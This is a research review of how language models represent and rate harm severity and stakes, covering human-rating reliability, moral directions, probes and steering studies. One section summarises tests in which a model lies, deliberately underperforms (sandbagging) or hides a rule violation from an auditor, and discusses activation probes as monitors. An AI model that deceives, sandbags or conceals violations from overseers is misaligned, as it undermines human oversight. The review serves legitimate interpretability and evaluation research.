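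A model's stated ratings use the same units as human ratings, so a researcher can see whether the model rates harms too high or too low. Activation readings are in different units, so a researcher can compare only the order and relative spacing of harms with human ratings, not their level.

### How far people agree with each other

People disagree about harm, which limits how well any signal can correlate with their ratings. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example of 0 and a request for help trafficking children as the example of 100. The raters disagreed most about prompts of moderate to high harm, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

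The ratings also depended on who gave them. People with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ratings. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime were rated as more harmful, and those involving psychological or social harm as less harmful. Li, Mire and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to immediate, tangible dangers. If so, the ratings may reflect how likely or close a harm seems as well as its severity.

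The limit on correlation depends on the reliability of the average ratings, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between items:

*R* = (*V* − *s*²/*n*) / *V*

Here *V* is the variance of the average ratings across items, *s*² is the variance among people rating the same item, and *n* is the number of people per item. A model that matched the underlying human opinion perfectly would have a correlation of only √*R* with the measured averages.

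*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) provides enough detail for a rough estimate. In the study, 247 people in the UK rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotypes on a five-point scale, with about 7.9 people rating each stereotype. The average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.59, and ratings of the same stereotype had a typical standard deviation of 1.00. The variance of the averages was therefore about 0.35, of which about 0.13 was noise. This gives a reliability of 0.64 and a ceiling of about 0.80 on any signal's correlation with the average ratings.

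The same ceiling applies to stated ratings and activation readings, because the noise is in the human averages. Using more raters raises the ceiling by reducing that noise. With 100 people per item, the noise variance would be about a thirteenth as large as with eight.

### The moral direction in BERT

The best-known early comparison with activations was about right and wrong rather than severity. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into templates to form questions such as "Should I lie?", and used a version of BERT that turns each sentence into one vector. They averaged each verb's vectors across the templates, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the verbs varied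 most. This direction, which they called the moral direction, accounted for about 26% of the variance.

To score a new phrase, they projected its vector onto this direction and divided by the size of the score for "kill people", so that this phrase scored −1. They then compared the scores with people's yes-or-no answers to 117 questions about whether one should do something. The correlation was 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people recruited online. But directions built from random sets of verbs correlated moderately or not at all with the human answers.

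The human score was the share of people who answered yes, so it measured agreement that an act is wrong rather than how wrong it is. Every student answered no to both stealing money and killing people, so both acts got the same score. BERT scored killing people (−1.0) lower than stealing money (−0.7). But it also gave harming animals −1.0 and eating meat −0.6, although the students were evenly split on eating meat and most of the online group approved of it. The questions also ranged from greeting a friend to killing, so much of the correlation could come from BERT separating good acts from bad ones.

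### Moral ratings, grammar and price

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) compared models' stated ratings and activations with human judgements. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. They made four versions of each, with progressively more grammatical errors, and about 41 people rated each version for morality or grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. In a second set, they kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels, such as a cheap or expensive watch worn by the nurse at the kidney donation.

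The stated moral ratings of 34 chat models correlated strongly with people's. The correlation was 0.91 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.97–0.99 for the others.

These figures are weak evidence about severity because the sentences included seven good actions, three neutral ones and seven bad ones. Suppose people rated the good actions from 6 to 9 in even steps, the neutral ones at 0 and the bad ones from −4 to −10. Scores that only distinguished good, neutral and bad would still correlate with these ratings at 0.98, even though taking credit for a colleague's work would get the same score as a mass attack.

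The models did much worse at keeping morality out of other judgements. People's grammar and morality ratings were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.05), but many models rated the grammar of immoral sentences lower. Qwen2.5 7B gave a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar rating of −3.77. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water with "my retirement saving", which contains an error. Prices showed a similar problem:

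| Model | Grammar ratings: correlation with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: correlation with human moral ratings | Price ratings: correlation with real prices | Price ratings: correlation with moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
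| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

OLMo's price ratings therefore depended far more on whether the sentence described a good deed than on the object's price. The largest closed models mostly avoided this problem, but parameter count did not predict its size. Rare wording is unlikely to explain it, because Qwen2.5 7B's grammar and moral ratings still correlated at 0.40 when Cho and colleagues chose sentences that the model found about equally predictable at each level of grammar.

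The researchers built a moral direction from the activations of nine open models by subtracting the average for 48 very bad actions from the average for 48 very good ones. To validate it, they projected 464 other scenarios onto the direction. The projections correlated significantly with people's average moral ratings, although the paper shows the sizes of the correlations only in a plot. Different kinds of judgement also overlapped inside the models. In Qwen2.5 7B, projections onto the moral and grammar directions correlated at up to 0.75 across the test sentences. Chat training probably didn't cause the overlap, since the three base models they checked also had it.

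### What leakage would do to a severity scale

If grammatical errors raised a severity reading, badly written requests would look more dangerous than they are. Suppose the reading rose by 1 for each level of severity and by 0.5 for each error. A level 6 request with no errors would read 6, while a level 4 request with five errors would read 6.5. People writing in a second language would then seem to ask for worse things than they did.

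Grammatical errors barely affected the stated moral ratings, but they did affect the activations in some models. At the layers Cho and colleagues selected for their main analysis, grammar had a significant effect on the moral projection in three of the nine models. For one of the three, Gemma 2 9B, a separate layer-by-layer analysis found no effect at the same layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the effect was absent at the selected layer but significant at 14 of the 27 layers tested. A severity reading could therefore be fairly independent of grammar at one layer and noticeably affected by it at the next.

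Leakage in the other direction would affect attempts to measure severity through a related quantity, such as financial loss. If moral badness influenced a measurement of the money lost, a theft of £10,000 might score differently from an accidental loss of the same amount. The sign of this error could also depend on the layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and price projections had a correlation of 0.37 at an early layer and −0.80 at a middle one, so a correction that worked at the early layer would increase the error at the middle one.

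Cho and colleagues partly removed the leakage by reversing the component of the activations along the moral direction while the model gave its ratings. At the best layer in Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved at some middle layers, and ratings of animal size, a control, did not change. Deleting the component had not produced reliable results.

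This correction would work poorly for a severity scale because it damages the moral scale itself. In the middle layers, it reduced the correlation between Qwen's stated moral ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. A severity scale needs the opposite correction, one that removes the influence of grammar and price but keeps the information about harm.

### Activations and graded human judgements

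*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether activations follow degrees of moral judgement. The study used judgements of everyday actions and sorted the actions into ten moral categories, including harm and its opposite, care. Each action had a score for how typical it was of its category. For example, a killing is a more typical case of harm than a slap.

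In 23 open models, Li, Teng and colleagues averaged the activations for the most typical actions in each category to get a prototype, then checked whether more typical actions lay closer to it. Even at the best layer for each model and category, the rank correlation averaged only 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. It was about 0.10 higher for vices than for the matching virtues, which they take as a possible sign that models represent degrees of wrongdoing better than degrees of virtue. Linear probes also did poorly, explaining at most 34% of the variance in the scores for care and harm.

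Low human agreement may account for part of this. Each score came from a single annotator, so the correlation between two such annotators is the largest share of the variance that any probe could explain. If that correlation were 0.5, for example, a probe that explained 34% of the variance would account for about two thirds of the explainable variance.

The scores also combine the annotator's judgement with an agreement score, and they measure typicality, which is not quite the same as severity. For example, wanting to hear a recording of someone dying counts as a highly typical case of degradation, though the wish alone injures nobody. Similarity to a prototype may also be a poor measure of severity, because it can depend on a harm's topic as well as its degree.

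The same study provides good evidence that a model's stated ratings can improve with little change in its internal ones, and vice versa. Li, Teng and colleagues trained four models on 251,334 human judgements in two ways. Standard training on preferred answers raised the accuracy of the models' stated judgements to 69–78%, but it hardly changed the correlation between similarities in their activations and similarities in the human judgements, which began at about 0.05. Training the activations directly raised this correlation to 0.24–0.28 but improved the stated judgements only slightly, and in one model hardly at all. A model's good ratings are therefore weak evidence that its activations contain a matching scale.

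Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, but they tested categories of moral concern rather than degrees of severity. They built directions for five concerns, such as care and fairness, in 14 models and applied them to Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern. They conclude that the models distinguish these concerns much as people do. A model could do this well and still represent a broken promise and a murder as equally harmful.

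A limited literature search found no study that correlates activations with human ratings of the severity of crimes or harmful requests, though one may exist. The PluriHarms prompts would suit such a study because 100 people rated each prompt, but researchers would still need severity ladders to rule out effects of wording and topic.

### Correlation, bias and slope

Three numbers describe different ways in which a model's ratings can depart from people's. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line. Bias is the average difference between them. Slope is the change in the model's rating for each extra point in the human rating. In this invented example, each model has a different fault:

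| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Harm 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Harm 3 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Harm 4 | 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Bias | | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A's ratings are all too low and Model B's span too narrow a range, but both correlate perfectly with human ratings. If a company treated ratings of 7 or more as severe, both models would miss the harm that people rate at 8. Adding 2 to A's ratings and stretching B's over a wider range would correct these errors. No such adjustment can fix Model C, which puts the harms in the wrong order.

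*StereoTales* shows these differences in real models. Le Jeune and colleagues had 23 models write about 650,000 stories in ten languages and looked for traits that the models combined unusually often, such as being Jewish and working in finance. The same models and the human panel then rated how strongly they agreed that each combination reinforces a harmful stereotype. These ratings measure how sure the raters are of the harm, not how severe the harm is.

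The models' average ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.64, about four fifths of the estimated ceiling. Individual models correlated with the human averages at 0.46–0.59. For comparison, the same estimate of human noise implies that a typical panel member would correlate with the average of eight others at only about 0.34.

The table below uses each model's regression line to calculate its expected rating for stereotypes that people rated 2 or 4 on average.

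| Model | Correlation | Slope | Expected rating where people average 2 | Expected rating where people average 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.59 | 1.01 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.60 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-4o have nearly the same correlation with human ratings, but for stereotypes that people considered mild, the two models' ratings differ by more than a point on a five-point scale. Google's Gemini and Gemma models rated harm lower than people did for almost every kind of trait.

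Noise in the human averages flattens the slopes, so even a model that matched the underlying human opinion perfectly would have a slope of about 0.64 here, equal to the reliability. GPT-4o's slope of 0.60 is therefore close to ideal, while a slope near 1 suggests that a model spreads the stereotypes further apart than people do. However, models gave the highest rating less often than people did, 1.7% of the time compared with 5.2%.

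The bias also varied by topic. On average, the models underrated stereotypes about age, religion, income, education and immigration status by 0.13–0.31 points, and overrated those about gender by 0.12. This pattern remained similar across companies after Le Jeune and colleagues adjusted for each model's overall level. The panel was entirely British and about 90% white, so the models might underrate or overrate different topics when compared with another panel.

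The level of activation readings can also shift between datasets, so Tsatsos advises anyone who deploys a harm probe to recalibrate it and measure its false alarms on their own data.

### Strict and lenient raters

An August 2026 study separated a rater's general strictness from the content of what they rated. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a collection of social media comments that people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. They gave the same questions to nine models and analysed the answers with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing:

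log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

The left side compares the probability that a rater chooses answer *k* with that of the next milder answer. Here *θ* is the comment's hatefulness, *δ* is how hateful a comment must be before people tend to agree with the question, *α* is the rater's strictness, and *τ*ₖ is the extra threshold for answer *k*.

Suppose a comment has a *θ* of 2, the question has a *δ* of 1 and *τ*ₖ is 0. For a rater with an *α* of 0, the right side is 1, so the odds are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. This rater picks the more hateful of the two answers 73% of the time. For the same comment, a rater with an *α* of 1 does so 50% of the time, and one with an *α* of −1 does so 88% of the time.

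*α* is usually called "severity", meaning how much evidence a rater demands before calling a comment hateful, not how bad the harm is. A rater with high severity therefore labels fewer comments hateful.

All nine models had a lower *α* than the median person, so they labelled comments as hateful more readily. In a wider group of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be stricter (*r* = 0.52). The models still ordered the comments much as people did. A scale built only from the models' answers had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scale. This is far higher than the correlations in *StereoTales*, perhaps because each score combines ten questions and the comments range from supportive to genocidal.

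The models applied the label "hate speech" more readily than their overall strictness scores predicted, but they were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret these three questions more literally. The thresholds between answers to these questions were also out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably indicate a more hateful comment. If ratings of harm severity behaved similarly, they would be least reliable for the most severe harms.

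Strictness also depended on the target of the comment and the order of the questions. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general strictness predicted. When the questions ran from genocide down to sentiment, four models became significantly stricter. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by nearly half.

Models therefore don't consistently overrate or underrate harm. They labelled hateful comments more readily than people did, but on average they rated stereotypes as slightly less harmful. The emotional tone of a description can also shift a model's stated rating. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that positive emotion raised seven models' ratings of how acceptable an action was by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, while negative emotion lowered them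 by up to 1.15. The less capable models shifted more.

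## Measuring perceived stakes beyond misuse

A parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler means no harm, but a wrong answer could injure the child. The stakes are also high when someone asks whether to put their whole pension into one company's shares, or whether their chest pain can wait until Monday. A good harm reading would be low for all three questions, because harm directions come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. If a model represents how much depends on its answer, it must use a different signal.

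Claude's "afraid" vector, whose activation rose with the Tylenol dose, may be part of a signal of perceived stakes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) searched for such a signal directly by training probes to recognise high-stakes interactions, defined as those in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. This definition combines severity with likelihood, so a remote chance of disaster and a near-certain moderate loss could both count as high stakes.

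### Training a probe on stakes

GPT-4o wrote the training data in two steps. It first generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same field and involving the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea, and another teacher's class is losing interest in its compost bin. Following instructions to make the two messages as similar as possible, GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send. McKenzie and colleagues varied the language, tone, length and style across pairs so that the probe couldn't rely on them.

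These pairs are much less closely matched than the steps of a severity ladder. Illegal dumping and composting, for example, are different topics, so a probe could learn which topics usually have high stakes without learning to compare two situations within a topic.

GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and its own confidence in the rating. McKenzie and colleagues discarded messages with a stakes score of 4–7 or a confidence below 8, which left about 8,000 messages. They labelled scores of 1–3 as low stakes and 8–10 as high stakes.

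The probes used the residual stream at layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, which the researchers chose by cross-validation on the synthetic data. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways to get one score from a message's many tokens:

| Probe | How it combines the tokens |
|---|---|
| Mean | Averages the scores of all tokens |
| Max | Takes the highest token score |
| Last token | Scores only the final token |
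| Max of rolling means | Averages every run of 40 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average |
| Softmax | Takes a weighted average in which higher-scoring tokens count for more |
| Attention | Takes a weighted average with weights that the probe learns separately |

The attention probe learns two vectors, *θ*_v and *θ*_q. The first gives each token a score for stakes, and the second determines how much that token counts. If *a*ᵢ is the activation vector at token *i*, the combined score is

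*f* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (*θ*_v · *a*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ = e^(*θ*_q · *a*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*θ*_q · *a*ⱼ)

The weights *w*ᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The probe then converts *f* into a probability with the same formula as a logistic probe, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)).

Suppose a message has three tokens with stakes scores of −1, 0 and 3, and the products *θ*_q · *a*ᵢ are 0, 0 and 2. The weights are then about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so *f* is about 2.25 and the probability is about 0.9. A plain average of the scores would give 0.67 and a probability of 0.66. The weights can also lower the result. In one real message, the word "jammer" had a high stakes score, but the probe gave the most weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes.

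The attention, softmax and mean probes, which all use every token, did best overall. The last-token probe was consistently poor, although last-token readings work well for blunt harmful requests. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the last-token probe did poorly because stakes often depend on context from the whole conversation.

### Six outside datasets

McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six existing datasets, again using GPT-4o's labels and excluding examples scored 4–7. They balanced each dataset so that half of the examples were high-stakes. The last two columns show how often two human annotators agreed on whether an example was high-stakes or low-stakes, and how often an annotator agreed with GPT-4o.

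| Dataset | Content | Test examples | Two annotators agree | Annotator and GPT-4o agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 80% | 89% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 79% | 87% |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 604 | 85% | 93% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 78% | 84% |
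| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 85% | 92% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 1,513 | 58% | 75% |

The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on these datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. Probes on smaller models did nearly as well (0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B). Two of the six datasets contain many malicious requests, so the probes may score well partly by detecting misuse. The medical datasets are better evidence that a probe can detect stakes where nobody intends harm.

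An AUROC of 0.916 still leaves many errors at a strict threshold. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes cases, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they tried as a classifier detected 55%. They therefore recommend the probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model. It suits this role because it reuses activations the chat model has already computed, so it uses about a millionth of the compute of a separate classifier.

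The strongest baseline was Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to classify a conversation's stakes. The paper reports its mean AUROC as 0.929 in a comparison of model sizes and 0.970 in a table about step-by-step reasoning, and doesn't explain the difference. A typo seems unlikely, because the values for the prompted Llama-3.1-8B also differ by about 0.04 (0.877 and 0.916). The two analyses may have used different prompts or different parts of the data.

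Prompting beats the probe on either figure, but by very different margins. Given one high-stakes and one low-stakes conversation, the probe would put them in the wrong order 8.4% of the time. The prompted model would do so 7.1% of the time on the first figure, which makes the probe nearly as good, and 3.0% of the time on the second, which means the probe makes almost three times as many errors.

After further training on examples from the outside datasets, the probes did better than the prompted model, which suggests that the activations do contain the missing information. The first probes had probably learned an incomplete version of the concept from the synthetic messages.

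### Gradation without the middle scores

McKenzie and colleagues used a ten-point scale only to produce two labels. They excluded examples scored 4–7 from both the training and test data, though these could best distinguish a graded signal from a yes-or-no one. The AUROC therefore can't show which kind of signal the probe found.

The calibration plots look more like a test of gradation, because they compare the probe's output with GPT-4o's average stakes rating. The curves lie mostly above the line of perfect calibration, which means the probe usually underestimated stakes relative to GPT-4o's ratings. Rescaling the outputs could correct a consistent underestimate, though calibration was especially poor on the Mental Health and MTS Dialog datasets.

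Even perfect calibration would not show that the probe detects moderate stakes. Suppose the examples to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 have an average rating of 5.5. None of them can be rated near 5.5, because the researchers discarded all such examples. Half might be trivial situations rated 2 and half grave ones rated 9, in which case a probability of 0.5 would mean that the probe fails to distinguish between the two groups.

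An easy first test would be to score the discarded examples with the probe. One describes journalists checking claims about an organic farming scheme. They are under no immediate pressure, but their credibility and a community's hopes are at stake. If the probe tracks degrees of stakes, its readings for such examples should fall between those for the two groups it was trained on, and should rise from the examples rated 4 to those rated 7.

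The probe must have learned more than vocabulary, although a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, was 88.9% accurate on the training data. The words "crisis", "crucial" and "emergency" were among the best predictors of high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes. McKenzie and colleagues removed the messages that relied most on such words. They also trained a more refined word-based classifier, which did far worse than the attention probe on the outside datasets.

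The probe still made some errors because of vocabulary. It classified a message from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, and the classification changed when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes made the probe less accurate in serious situations. It also gave high scores to some very short posts, such as "What's the schedule?", that contain almost no information about stakes.

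### Who decides what is high-stakes?

GPT-4o assigned the labels on a scale from "extremely low-stakes" to "extremely high-stakes", but its instructions didn't define stakes. Even if the probe reproduces these labels well, it may have learned GPT-4o's particular idea of the concept.

To check GPT-4o's labels, the paper's main contributors rated 20 examples from each outside dataset on the same ten-point scale, with two people rating each example. After they converted the ratings to high or low, annotators agreed with GPT-4o in 87% of cases and with each other in 78%. Two people who each departed from GPT-4o's labels on a random 13% of examples would agree with each other about 77% of the time, so the result gives little sign of a shared human view that GPT-4o missed.

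However, the annotators were researchers who had designed the study and written the prompt, so their understanding of "high-stakes" might be closer to the prompt's wording than a patient's, an accountant's or a firefighter's would be. The check also covered only 120 examples, and filtering had already removed the ambiguous cases.

The ratings are too noisy to rank situations finely. An annotator's score differed from GPT-4o's by 1.57 points on average, and two annotators' scores differed by 1.69, while the high-stakes group spans only two points, from 8 to 10. To test whether a probe ranks serious situations correctly, researchers would need more raters per example or direct comparisons between pairs of situations.

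### Urgency in medical cases

Medicine has a more concrete scale, because triage sorts patients by how soon they need care. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports probes for urgency in three models, one with 4 billion parameters, one with 12 billion, and a Qwen model. As the models processed case descriptions, the probes identified emergencies with an AUROC of 0.954–1.000. Probes for four levels of urgency averaged an AUROC of 0.976–0.993.

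The four-level result is more relevant to gradation than McKenzie and colleagues' two labels, because it includes intermediate cases. But this AUROC measures how well each level separates from the other three, so four unrelated detectors, one per level, could score as well as a single scale. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could project all the cases onto one direction and check whether the levels appear in order.

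The signal was weaker at the token where the models gave their decision. The AUROC for emergencies fell to 0.87–0.88 in the smallest model and 0.80–0.84 in the 12-billion-parameter one. In Qwen it was 0.49–0.53, no better than guessing. The model may have moved the information elsewhere or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, a signal that is strong early in a prompt may not be available when the model answers.

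Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a large gap between a model's activations and its advice. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. Probes of its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the hazards, or 45%. The researchers counted warnings by searching the replies for words related to emergencies and urgency, so they may have missed some appropriate warnings that were worded differently.

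The probe's score may also partly reflect how the researchers assembled the cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 hazards, while the other 200 were real patient messages with only 12 hazards. A classifier that detected only whether a case was written for the study would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did much better than that, but its score on the physician's 200 cases alone would be a fairer measure of what the model encodes about hazards. The physicians also labelled how severe each hazard was, which would allow a direct test of gradation, but the probe's target was only whether a hazard was present.

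Basu and colleagues then tried to make the model act on the information. They trained a sparse autoencoder and found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but raising the 20 most strongly associated ones corrected none of the 79 missed hazards. Steering along the direction from missed hazards to detected ones worked best. At high strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 but made the model miss 4 hazards it had previously flagged. That direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the one separating hazardous from harmless cases, so the experiment doesn't show what increasing the hazard signal itself would do.

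### Stakes and deception

Even without steering, a researcher can check whether a model's behaviour changes with the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's stakes ratings with how deceptively Llama-3.3-70B behaved in five existing sets of tests. The result depended on the kind of deception:

| Test | How deception changed as stakes rose |
|---|---|
| AI Liar, in which a scenario gives the model a reason to lie | Increased |
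| Sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly on a test | Increased |
| Roleplaying, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie | No clear pattern |
| MASK, in which a prompt pressures the model to contradict its beliefs | No clear pattern |
| AI Audit, in which the model may hide a possible rule violation from an auditor | Decreased |

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that Llama may treat larger violations as more important to report, which would explain the decrease in the audit test. In MASK, the ratings followed the pressure in the prompt more closely than whether the model lied. High stakes can apparently encourage either honesty or dishonesty, depending on the situation, so a monitor can't treat a high reading as a warning of deception.

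These comparisons also used GPT-4o's ratings of the text rather than readings from Llama's activations, so they show how behaviour varied with the situation but not whether an internal stakes signal influenced it.

### Steering towards high stakes

Bajwa and Poesio give more direct evidence in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They built high-stakes directions in Llama-3.1-8B from 3,000 of McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic messages, then tested the directions both as probes and for steering.

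Used as probes, the directions reached an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out synthetic messages but at most 0.774 on the HH-RLHF conversations. McKenzie and colleagues' probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.95 on the same conversations. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model represents stakes more clearly. Model size probably isn't the whole explanation, because McKenzie and colleagues' probe on the same 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.887 over the six datasets. The directions' smaller training set may also have contributed.

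For steering, Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 would move the average low-stakes activation to the average high-stakes one. They added the directions at layers 6 to 10 and measured two effects. In the first test, the model read a low-stakes transcript under steering and then answered whether its stakes were high. If *D* is the average probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the effect is

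(*D*_steered − *D*_low) / (*D*_high − *D*_low)

An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model judged steered low-stakes transcripts as it normally judges high-stakes ones.

In the second test, the model wrote a reply under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated from 1 to 10 how urgently the reply treated the situation. The mean-difference direction had the largest effects:

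| Steering strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic messages: effect on judgement | −4.30 | −4.24 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Synthetic messages: urgency of replies | 2.46 | 3.08 | 4.08 | 5.88 | 7.54 |
| Real conversations: effect on judgement | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.34 |
| Real conversations: urgency of replies | 1.58 | 1.79 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.38 |

On the synthetic messages, the replies became more urgent with every increase in steering strength, as expected if the model uses a graded stakes signal. But each figure is an average over only 24 replies, and the average would also rise smoothly if each reply were either calm or panicked and stronger steering produced more panicked ones. The distribution of individual ratings could distinguish between these explanations. Bajwa and Poesio didn't check Haiku's ratings against human ones. At a strength of 2, the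 replies also became less coherent.

Steering along the direction changed how the model judged the stakes of the real conversations but had little effect on its replies. At a strength of 2, the model was more inclined to label steered low-stakes conversations high-stakes than to label real high-stakes ones that way, but the urgency of its replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38.

Urgency is also an imperfect measure of whether a model takes stakes seriously. In one demonstration, the steered model responded to an ordinary message about a holiday as if it described a life-threatening emergency. A model that correctly recognised high stakes might instead calmly ask for missing details, double-check a dosage or admit uncertainty. If steering produced more of this care in serious cases, that would be better evidence that the direction represents stakes and not just an alarmed writing style.

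### Readable directions and the size of a bet

Bets give a more exact measure of behaviour because their size is a number. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studies the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss on paper but less once the loss is settled. The study tests whether a model uses information about a financial situation that researchers can read from its activations, although whether a loss is settled is different from how much is at stake.

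Walsh and Barkett built a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt described a settled outcome and the other an open one. The settled prompt scored higher on this direction in 91% of 756 held-out pairs, and in 81% of another 324 pairs in which the model had to place a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs or choose an investment risk.

When the researchers accounted for differences between the prompts, such as the subject and the amount of money involved, a reading one standard deviation higher went with a bet only 5 francs higher, which was not statistically significant. Without this adjustment, the increase was a statistically significant 84 francs. Within matched pairs, differences in readings and bets had a correlation of only 0.07.

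Steering along the direction didn't control the bets either. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs at four positive strengths, and by 12 at the one negative strength. If the direction governed risk-taking, reversing it should have lowered the bets. The median change was zero at every strength.

The steering may have been too weak to change Gemma's bets, which could explain the null result. It was applied at one layer and only at the final token. In a separate check, Walsh and Barkett steered Gemma while it classified situations as settled or open, which should be the easiest judgement to change. The share it classified as settled rose only from 14% to 20%. They treat this check as a diagnostic, partly because some prompts repeated the instructions.

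A direction can change how much a model bets if researchers derive it from the model's own betting. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had models play a slot machine that lost 10% of each bet on average in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they subtracted the average activations before small bets from those before large ones. Adding the resulting direction changed how much both models bet, more clearly in Gemma. Sparse autoencoder features that predicted risky play didn't have this effect.

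Together, these studies suggest that a direction for describing a situation can differ from a direction for acting in it. But a direction for large bets may only make the model write larger numbers, without representing stakes. To find out whether perceived stakes affect a decision, researchers would have to build a direction from situations with different stakes and test it on choices not used to build it.

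### Stated feelings about gains and losses

Stakes include what could go right as well as what could go wrong. In October 2026, Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, reported how models' stated feelings change with the size of a gain or loss. They asked ten models how they would feel about winning or losing amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), and fitted a power law to the ratings:

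*v*(*x*) = *β* *x*^*ρ*

Here *x* is the amount in pounds, *v* is the strength of the stated feeling, and *β* is the value of *v* for £1. The exponent *ρ* determines how quickly the feeling grows with the amount. If *ρ* is 1, ten times the money produces ten times the feeling, while if *ρ* is near 0, the amount hardly matters.

When nine chat models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had a *β* of 18.4 and an exponent of 0.20 for gains, so its expected rating was 18.4 for winning £1 and 18.4 × 10^0.20, or about 29, for winning £10. Ten times the money raised the stated feeling by only 58%. Across the nine models' exponents, that increase would range from 2% to 134%.

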